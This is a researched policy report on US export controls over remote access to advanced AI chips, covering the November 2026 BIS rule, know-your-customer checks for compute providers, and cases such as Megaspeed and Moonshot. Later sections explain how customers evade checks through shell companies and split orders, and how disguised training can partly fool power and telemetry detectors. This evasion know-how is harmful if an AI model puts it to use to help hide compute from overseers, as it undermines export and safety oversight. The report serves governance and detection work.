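The EU's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, but it places the duty on the developer, who must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes that amount. The cloud provider that supplied the chips has no matching duty.

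The threshold is low compared with earlier US policy. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Under guidance from May 2025, exporters were to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The 95 eight-chip H100 servers needed to reach the new threshold would draw only about one megawatt.

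### What the threshold counts

The threshold measures the capacity that restricted companies can use, so nobody has to calculate how many operations they performed. A data centre can work out that capacity from its contracts and billing records, even on the first day of a rental, before a large training run has made much progress.

The total covers the whole data centre, not each customer. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same data centre, their combined 800 chips exceed the threshold. A single Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 chips in all, without putting any of the ten over the threshold.

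The bureau anticipated part of this problem by adding together the capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the connection is only digital. A cloud firm with several sites on one platform would therefore struggle to treat them as separate. It is less clear what happens if the customer links the sites. Ten unrelated operators may not know that they share a customer, and the customer could avoid a live link by training at each site in turn.

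The bureau also interprets an older provision, § 744.23, as already requiring a licence if a restricted company is a data centre's main remote user, with more than 50% of its total computing power. If a centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, the rental is below the new threshold of 12 million TPP but fails the 50% test. Renting 1,000 H100s to the same company from a centre with 100,000 passes the 50% test but exceeds the new threshold.

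Neither test applies to chips inside the United States. As National Law Review points out, § 744.24 covers exports and transfers abroad, and a chip in a Virginia data centre has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 chips there without triggering this rule, although other US laws might apply.

### What the seller has to ask

The licence requirement applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the restricted use. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. The new rule also sets out what a seller must ask.

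Suppose a server builder plans to sell 200 eight-chip servers to a data centre in Norway, which will rent 800 of the 1,600 H100 chips to a Dutch software company. The server builder must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to the bureau. The information must show whether anyone in China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. If the Dutch company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the server builder needs a licence. The bureau included indirect ownership and control because it expected companies to restructure or spin off subsidiaries to avoid the rule.

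The ownership check misses a Dutch company that is independent but works for a restricted company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also covers a customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. The data centre knows how many chips it rents to the Dutch company and can look up the company's owners, but it normally cannot tell who will receive the finished model. It has to ask the Dutch company, and the server builder then relies on the data centre's account of the answer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle the data centre to this information.

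If the Norwegian data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, the rule treats this as a red flag, a warning sign that an exporter must resolve before going ahead. Unless the server builder resolves it, the bureau will presume that the builder knew of a prohibited use. A confidentiality clause in the data centre's contracts would presumably be no excuse, because the presumption applies even when the centre is unable to answer.

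Under § 744.24, a chip seller needs no licence if it knows nothing, but it loses that position if it fails to collect the information. The oil price cap started from the opposite position, with an American insurer liable even for an innocent breach unless it had collected an attestation, but in practice both rules make companies collect paperwork.

A false answer is harder to deal with than no answer. If the data centre sends a complete and plausible file that conceals the Shenzhen parent, the server builder can argue that it did not know. Like the oil insurers, it has little reason to investigate. The rule makes wilful ignorance harder, but it still relies on statements from the data centre and its customer, both of whom want the sale to go through.

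### Conditions that travel with the hardware

The November rule still applies after delivery. If the Norwegian data centre starts with only European customers and later rents 800 of the chips to a Chinese company, that counts as an in-country transfer, and the data centre needs a licence from the bureau even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

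A seller that ships without a licence has to tell the recipient about this duty and about the bureau's know-your-customer guidance. Nvidia will therefore have to inform any server builder or distributor to which it exports chips, and these partners must do the same when they export the servers or transfer them abroad. A small reseller at the end of the chain may be the only company dealing directly with the data centre, in which case every company above it depends on how carefully the reseller questions the data centre.

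The conditions still apply when the chips are built into a foreign product. US export rules normally exempt foreign-made items that contain only a small proportion of American parts (the *de minimis* allowance), but anyone who knows of a prohibited use under § 744.24 cannot rely on that exemption.

The bureau also became less willing to accept attestations from chip factories. Its earlier rules presumed that certain advanced chips were controlled data-centre chips, but some factories and approved packaging companies could rebut this presumption by attesting to the finished chip's characteristics. According to the National Law Review summary, the November rule narrows this option if the chip's designer has links to China, several other groups of countries or five newly controlled countries. The designer itself must now generally have approval.

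### Exceptions and monthly reports

A data centre can serve restricted companies above the threshold without a licence if they use the computing only for a "commercial recommender system". This means software, like that used by online shops and social media companies, that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content but cannot generate new content. The company relying on the exception must report the arrangement to the bureau.

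TikTok's parent company, which uses data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, has an obvious use for such an exception. But the same chips could also train a language model, and a data-centre operator that doesn't read its customers' code can't directly confirm that the chips are used only for the permitted purpose, as the rule requires.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no restricted company will use them. The bureau sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will divert chips. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain pre-approved companies, but most other summaries name only the five countries.

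A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States does not need this licence for the five countries, as long as the supplier reports to the bureau every month. Each report names the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Officials will be able to compare this record of where chips went with the machines they find on a visit, but the reports do not cover how the chips are later used.

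### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centres that were providing "significant" computing to restricted companies before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

The rule is unclear on several points. WilmerHale notes that it does not define "significant" for this purpose, though the bureau seems to have the 12 million TPP threshold in mind. The rule also does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. A data centre with a three-year contract may therefore have to decide quickly whether to apply for a licence, stop serving its customer or reduce the number of chips.

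### Does the bureau have the power to regulate renting?

The main argument against the rule is that it contradicts the bureau's own earlier advice. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014. The bureau reasoned that the provider was not sending the customer any goods, software or technology. When a Chinese company logs in to a server in Malaysia, for example, the chips stay in Malaysia.

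The bureau can reply that § 744.24 regulates the chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it authority over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, and it treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer. This argument is strong for a new shipment to a data centre that already plans to serve restricted companies, but weaker for chips that reached their owner lawfully years ago and have not moved since.

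The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the bureau thought it needed a new law. Supporters could answer that the bill would only confirm a power the bureau already had. The bill won some support from both parties but has not become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

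Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, so when the bureau stopped enforcing that rule, some companies were unsure whether the requirement had stayed in force. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that it had, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* adds that, until further notice, data centres do not have to stop using chips they received without the necessary licence.

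In November the bureau stated that the phrase "for an entity" had always covered chips that a restricted company mainly used remotely, and that companies in violation should disclose it voluntarily. A company that had relied on the old cloud opinion could therefore have broken the law for three years without realising it. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable", which seems fair because the 2023 text did not mention remote use.

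The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale reads the announcement as evidence that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule. This does not make the rule invalid, but the bureau will have to interpret and enforce a text it did not write.

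Even if a court decided that the bureau cannot regulate renting, the bureau could still refuse licences for new chips. It has also warned that it may act against countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them or adding licence requirements, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Data centres that plan to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips therefore have a strong reason to answer a seller's questions, even if their lawyers doubt that the rule is valid, while those that already have all the chips they want have much less reason.

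## Checking who the customer is, and how the check is evaded

A data centre can answer a chip seller's questions about its customers only if it has checked those customers itself. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed requiring cloud providers to run such checks on the largest users of cloud computing. At the time, US law did not require cloud firms to verify a customer's identity before renting it advanced chips.

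### A check on one large customer

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 from an American cloud firm for six months. Egan and Heim expect a customer of this size to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, so the provider has time to examine the customer before the chips are in use.

The provider first asks the customer company for its registered name and office, proof of incorporation, tax number, articles of association, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. It then compares the answers with government registries at home and abroad.

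Next it asks for the beneficial owners' names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and official identity numbers. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner: anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. A test based only on shares would miss every owner of a company split equally among five people. But control is harder to check than shareholding, because a share register doesn't record who gives the orders.

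The provider also needs to know where the money comes from. A young company with little revenue that orders tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing must have a backer, and the backer may be the real customer. Under the proposal, a company that could not explain its funding might lose access.

The customer then states in general terms what it wants the chips for and names anyone it will sublet them to. The provider normally cannot read the customer's code, so Egan and Heim suggest that it compare the stated purpose with what it already knows from the order, such as the type of cluster and how the chips are networked.

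With this file, the provider looks for signs of high risk that the government has specified. The authors' suggestions include:

- a match with an official sanctions or export-control list
- owners, managers or board members with strong ties to a country of concern
- logins from such a country, or large data flows to or from it
- a request for far more computing than today's leading models need.

An innocent start-up with a director who also works at a Chinese research institute would match one of these signs, so a match is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government, which could tell it to stop serving them.

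The provider keeps monitoring customers after approving them. If the Singapore company said it would serve a finished model to the public, but its usage looks more like training, the provider should ask why. It should also repeat its questions when a customer orders much more than its project seemed to need. The provider keeps records of the customers it refuses as well as those it accepts, which would help investigators follow a company that tried one provider after another.

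### What the proposal took from banking

American banks have to identify their customers, assess risk, examine risky customers more closely, find the beneficial owners, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim's scheme includes a version of each duty.

They also drew lessons from the banks' failures. Between 1972 and 1985, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply across the industry and customers became more evasive.

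Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so a customer with $45,000 could evade the report by "structuring", which meant making five deposits of $9,000 on different days. A compute customer could similarly divide its project among several accounts, or pose as several companies. Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for recognising when several accounts belong to one customer. They also want providers to share information, to catch customers who spread their orders among several providers.

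Competition law may limit what rival firms can tell each other. One solution in the paper is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. This would find a company that appeared on both lists under the same name, but it would miss an owner who used a different company at each provider unless the firms also compared owners' names.

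How much a customer gains by splitting into several identities depends on what the rule counts. Egan and Heim would count operations per customer, so each undetected new identity would start from zero. The US rule of November 2026 counts per data centre, so five Chinese subsidiaries renting in the same one would be no better off than a single subsidiary. Only an identity that hid the Chinese connection would help.

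### Why only very large users

Financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim wanted a much cheaper scheme. They suggested that checks start at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models in 2023. Only a handful of models had reached that level. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so any customer working at that scale could afford the cost of the paperwork.

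A lower threshold would have burdened ordinary developers and produced more information than officials could use. The paper also predicted few borderline cases, because most customers need either far less computing than a frontier developer or at least as much. It left other safeguards to deal with dangerous models that take little computing to train.

A fixed threshold would soon have covered more than a handful of customers. Egan and Heim expected the computing used for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, the biggest training run of 2023 would be between an eighth and a sixty-fourth the size of the biggest in 2026. They therefore wanted the government and industry to review the threshold regularly.

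The count also builds up as the customer works, so a provider may not know at the outset who will cross the line. The paper suggests warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off any customer that reaches it without having completed the check. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, and the Singapore company's 10,000 chips each delivered 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the time to reach it would be:

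10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The second warning would come after 23 days. Six days is little time to trace the ownership of a foreign group, so completing the check before signing the contract makes more sense.

### Companies without a traceable owner

A compute provider that looks up a company in a registry depends on whoever supplied the entry, often a corporate service provider, which is a firm that forms companies for clients. International rules require these firms to collect identity documents. If one doesn't, its client can get a properly registered company that nobody can trace to an owner. Zimmerman explains in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that a shell company can hold a bank account and own property. It could presumably also sign a cloud contract.

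Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether firms that form companies follow the rules on identifying customers. They posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms in 182 countries, asking for untraceable companies. Some of the imaginary customers seemed harmless, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. This method has an advantage over a survey, because a firm that ignores the rules is unlikely to admit it.

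*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (AJPS, 2014) found that firms in tax havens obeyed the rules significantly more often than firms in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the opposite of what many people would expect. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, and Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) put the combined total at over 12,000 requests.

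A compute provider may therefore be wrong to check customers less carefully because they are registered in a rich country. Egan and Heim's list of risk signs includes the countries that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards on money laundering, considers high-risk. In August 2023 these were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Screening for those three countries would not address careless company formation in the OECD.

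The experiment probably overstates how easily an anonymous company could rent 10,000 chips, because it tested what a firm asked for by email, and a customer would still have to satisfy a bank and then the cloud provider. Egan and Heim also hoped that a US register of beneficial owners, then due to start in January 2024, would make ownership harder to hide. They still expected some customers to keep trying to hide it, and suggested that government investigators make their own spot checks, which would be practical because so few companies rent on this scale.

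### Chinese companies that rented openly

Many Chinese companies did not need to hide who they were. More of them began training models abroad after April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced language models in data centres across South-East Asia, according to a Financial Times report relayed by ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*. They leased capacity from non-Chinese companies. A Singapore data-centre operator told the newspaper that the best models needed the best chips and that the practice was legal.

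An identity check would have found Alibaba's name immediately, but the operator had no clear duty to refuse the rental under the usual understanding at the time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes that understanding. The Bureau of Industry and Security now reads its 2023 rule as covering such rentals, so a data centre that kept good customer records in 2025 may hold evidence that it broke the rule.

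### Sellers and cloud firms in between

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, reportedly got access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a chain of companies. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* summarises the Journal's findings. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server builder in Silicon Valley, which sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat had reportedly already secured INF Tech as a customer.

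Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that a company in Jakarta operated the chips, and that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal. PC Gamer instead describes the chips as having made their way to China. Shipping the racks to Shanghai would have needed a licence, but renting them out from Jakarta apparently did not.

If Indosat did line up INF Tech before it bought the servers, Aivres could have learned who would use them by asking. A check of the buyer alone would have found an established Indonesian company. It would also have missed a Chinese connection on the seller's side, because a KYC check covers the customer's owners and not the seller's. Inspur, which the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2023 over claims that it had worked on Chinese military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. That share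 is above the 25% at which Egan and Heim would have a provider record a customer's owner.

ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* relays a Financial Times report that the Chinese technology company Tencent was the only user of Nvidia B200 chips run near Osaka by Datasection, a Japanese cloud firm, and would be the main user of a larger Datasection site in Sydney. NowNaw, a Tokyo company, acted as the intermediary. Datasection would not name the customer, saying only that it was a "large customer". It said Nvidia and the US Commerce Department had approved its use of the chips, and everyone involved said they were complying with the law.

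A check of the name on the contract might have found only NowNaw. Asking the intermediary to name its own customers, as Egan and Heim propose for anyone who sublets computing power, should have produced Tencent's name. Datasection probably already knew, because it had described the customer behind one contract as one of the world's largest cloud providers. What Datasection told officials matters under the bureau's new reading of its 2023 rule. If Tencent was the only user in Osaka, it had far more than half of the computing power there, and an approval that officials gave without knowing this may offer Datasection little protection.

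Both arrangements were well above the limit that the United States introduced in November 2026, as was a cluster that another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, discussed renting in Europe:

| Reported arrangement | Hardware | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the 12 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 32 GB200 racks | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent in Osaka | 5,000 B200 chips | 180 million | 15 |
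| Moonshot in Europe (discussed only) | 8,000 chips, if B200s | 288 million | 24 |

Datasection's agreements allow it to withdraw if the US rules on dealing with China change.

### Moonshot's search for capacity

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, tried to rent Nvidia Blackwell chips in European data centres in 2026. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) notes that none of CNBC's four sources reported a completed deal. Two said the company mainly wanted to serve its model to users, while a third also knew of interest in training.

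One source said that, under the proposal, Moonshot would pay 30% to 50% more up front than a customer from elsewhere. Cloud operators and their lenders wanted protection in case the United States later banned these rentals. Such a premium weakens the check because the provider earns the most from the customers it should question most closely.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, made a more serious allegation about Thailand. He wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and was using them there, probably for training. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe* describes the allegation as remote access through a facility in Thailand. At the time, the difference could decide whether the law had been broken. Servers that Moonshot had bought would have needed a licence even in Thailand, because its headquarters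 are in China, whereas renting someone else's servers was generally thought to be legal. Purchase records would show whether Moonshot had bought or rented the servers, but a customer check alone might not.

Moonshot did not comment on the allegation about Thailand or respond to CNBC about Europe. It rejected a separate accusation that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation (training on another model's answers). It told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, according to Euronext's *China's Moonshot talks Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*.

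Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Moonshot combined capacity from several cloud providers while developing K3. Moonshot would not have needed a false name to do this, since each provider sees only its own part of the total. Egan and Heim's proposed matching method would work well here, because the company's name would be the same on every provider's list.

### Who controlled Megaspeed

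The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is different because US authorities are conducting a criminal investigation. It also shows how little a share register can say about control. Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) traces the ownership:

- In 2015 the company began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video-game developer.
- In March 2023 it took its present name, and all its shares went to Huang Le Ltd. in the British Virgin Islands. Huang Le is the Chinese name of the businesswoman Alice Huang.
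- By November 2023 she was no longer a listed director, and her shares had gone to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman, Tan Yong Pong.

A check at the end of 2023 would therefore have found a Singaporean owner. But Singapore's government later said Alice Huang had been the chief executive, chair and one of the "key controllers". A short seller, Culper Research, quoted an employee as saying she was "actually still our boss". Short sellers profit when a company's share price falls, so the quote is weak evidence by itself, but the government's description supports it. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

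The "substantial control" test could have caught this if someone had interviewed staff or asked who signed the large orders. Megaspeed's accounts were another warning, because its total assets rose about 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion, which implies that it started the year with about $33 million. Anyone checking the source of its money should have asked who paid for the growth.

Even proof that Alice Huang controlled the company would not have made every sale to it illegal, because the 2023 export rule depended on where a buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters, not on the owner's nationality. Jones Day reads the November 2026 rule as also covering companies owned or controlled by individuals in China.

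A New York Times investigation in October 2025 reported that Megaspeed had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal, but the legality of serving Chinese customers from Malaysia or Indonesia was uncertain, as it was for the rentals by Alibaba and ByteDance. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, and Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers.

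Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The missing chips could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. But an inspector who only counts the chips on display cannot detect a shortfall without import records. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could compare their counts with those figures.

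US officials began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American officers inspected Megaspeed with Singapore police. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* takes this timeline from a November 2026 statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, and notes that the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang.

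The listing may not have stopped the supply. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, SpeedMatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, either directly or through other companies. Nvidia said the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If the report is accurate and the permission did not cover these shipments, screening every order against a list of the whole corporate group would have caught the direct ones. Catching orders placed through other companies would also have required asking who the final recipient was. Malaysian officials are investigating whether SpeedMatrix sent any of its chips abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*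 (2026).

Singapore investigated possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. It suspected Alice Huang of giving inaccurate information to play down her role, but did not find enough evidence that she had committed a crime. Standart's *Скандалът Nvidia трещи! Нови разкрития* reports that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export restrictions, though it expects companies to respect them. A company there can therefore break American rules without committing a local offence, unless it also makes false declarations.

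Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has cooperated with American inspections. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

### What Nvidia now asks of cloud firms

Nvidia asked the server makers Super Micro and Dell to confirm that buyers in South-East Asia still had the machines they had bought, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). This check can expose a buyer that has passed its servers on, but not one that keeps them and rents them to a customer it should have refused.

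In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told cloud firms to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Asked about this, a spokesperson said only that the United States "cannot win the AI race" if the world's infrastructure depends on foreign chips. The condition resembles the older US 50% test but is much looser than the new limit. A data centre with 1,550 H100s could rent 759 of them to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's condition, but it would need a licence under the new limit.

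Cloud firms must also join Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tracking system to remain official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. If the system reliably shows where the chips are, a customer like Megaspeed would find it harder to explain why an inspector could not find them, but Nvidia would still have to ask the cloud firm who was using the chips.

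## What a provider can tell about a workload without reading it

A cloud provider that knows who its customer is still has to find out what the customer is running. It normally can't read the code or data, but it has plenty of other evidence from the machines. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and learned that firms often already record how busy the chips are and how the machines communicate, to help them run their service efficiently.

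| Signal | Large training run | Serving a finished model | Scientific simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and layout of chips | Tens of thousands on one fast network | Groups that can work separately | Anything from one chip to a whole cluster |
| Utilisation | Fairly constant for weeks | Rises and falls with demand | Depends on the program |
| Power | A regular cycle, about once a second | Irregular | Sometimes regular |
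| Traffic between machines | Heavy, in a repeating pattern | Follows users' requests | Often repeats with each simulated time step |
| Traffic with the internet | Little | A constant stream of requests and answers | Usually little |

Billing records cover the first row and are enough to rule out a large training run for almost every customer. For the remaining customers, the provider needs the other signals.

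### Why training has a rhythm

Training a language model repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout a batch of text. The backward pass then calculates how much each weight contributed to the errors, and the optimiser update adjusts the weights. Serving a finished model needs only forward passes.

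Training on a token uses roughly three times as much energy as serving one, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). A provider can't apply this ratio directly, because it doesn't know how many tokens the customer processed. The timing of the power draw is more useful. A chip's current dips briefly during the optimiser update, when the chip moves a lot of data through its memory but does little arithmetic. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found this dip to be the most recognisable mark of training.

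On a large cluster, the chips also combine their results at the end of each step, and they draw less power while they do so. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models calculation as filling 55–80% of each step, with power falling by about 30% while the results are combined. Because all the chips pause their calculations together, the dips add up across a building instead of averaging out, and they are large enough that electricity grid operators treat them as an engineering problem.

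Serving has no such rhythm. A chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it reads a prompt, while its memory speed limits how fast it writes the answer. The software also keeps adding and removing users' requests, so the mix of work changes from moment to moment.

Scientific computing is harder to characterise because it includes so many kinds of program. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics. Counters inside the chip can help, since multiply-accumulate operations make up an unusually large share of the instructions in AI work. But a power meter may be unable to distinguish training from a simulation that alternates calculation and communication on a fixed cycle, or from a model processing a large batch of questions offline.

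### Two estimates of the same training run

A provider starts from the chips when it estimates a customer's FLOP, while the developer usually starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights. For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

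Suppose a customer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The developer's estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider knows neither of those numbers. Its records show that the customer had 24,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Provider's evidence | Utilisation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bills only | At most 100% | At most 1.9 × 10^26 |
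| Bills and a plausible range of utilisation | 30–50% | 5.6 to 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Bills and chip counters | 45%, measured | 8.4 × 10^25 |

The second row gives 7.5 × 10^25, plus or minus 25%, which agrees with the developer's figure. The measured figure in the third row is 1.2 × 10^25 higher than the developer's. There may be an innocent explanation, because the developer's formula covers only the arithmetic the model requires, while the counters record everything the chips execute. The customer may have repeated work after a crash, run tests, or recalculated intermediate results to save memory. Recalculating the whole forward pass during every backward pass would raise the count from six to eight operations per parameter per token, or 9.6 × 10^25 in total.

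But 1.2 × 10^25 operations would also be enough for a separate training run above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. A 17% error is tolerable for estimating the size of the main run, but much too large for determining whether the customer trained anything else.

### What a power meter leaves open

An outside inspector who trusts only a power meter has a far wider margin of error. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation on Nvidia A100 chips. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of the number format. Even among 16-bit operations it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, largely because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. The same amount of electricity could therefore power twice as many 16-bit operations in one workload as in another.

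The paper turns this uncertainty into a limit, β, on the undeclared work that a power reading cannot rule out. β is a fraction of what the machine could do at full capacity in the declared number format, and it equals the smaller of two quantities:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The energy used by a declared operation ranges from r_low to r_high, and a hidden operation uses at least r_hidden. The term b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to that of the declared work's format.

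With 16-bit declared work and 8-bit hidden work, the measurements give r_high = 2.19, r_low = 1.10, r_hidden = 0.51, b = 0.26 and γ = 2. The worst case comes when the declared work uses 42% of the machine:

energy limit = 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

capacity limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

The meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips process 8-bit numbers faster.

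This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once. The figure of 0.51 comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. In an actual test, the researchers hid 41%. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, as frontier training probably would, the bound falls to 66%. It falls to 5.9% under many further conditions, including that the inspector can observe the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet do reliably from outside. A cloud provider checking a customer is in a much better position than the inspector, because it also has the chip counters and the bills.

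### Classifiers and disguised training

Recognising training is easier than measuring it if the customer isn't trying to hide it. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that was 95% accurate on ordinary workloads, though they worried that even this error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that accuracy against deliberate disguise "has not been systematically tested", and that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Three papers have since filled part of this gap.

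| Study | Signal | Overall result | Result against disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in chip readings, once a second | 98.2% accurate | 92.2% on average for unfamiliar disguises, 43% for the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip, 10 million readings a second | 97% accurate | At least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power draw of a data centre | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | One disguise in eight hid up to 73% of five-minute periods |

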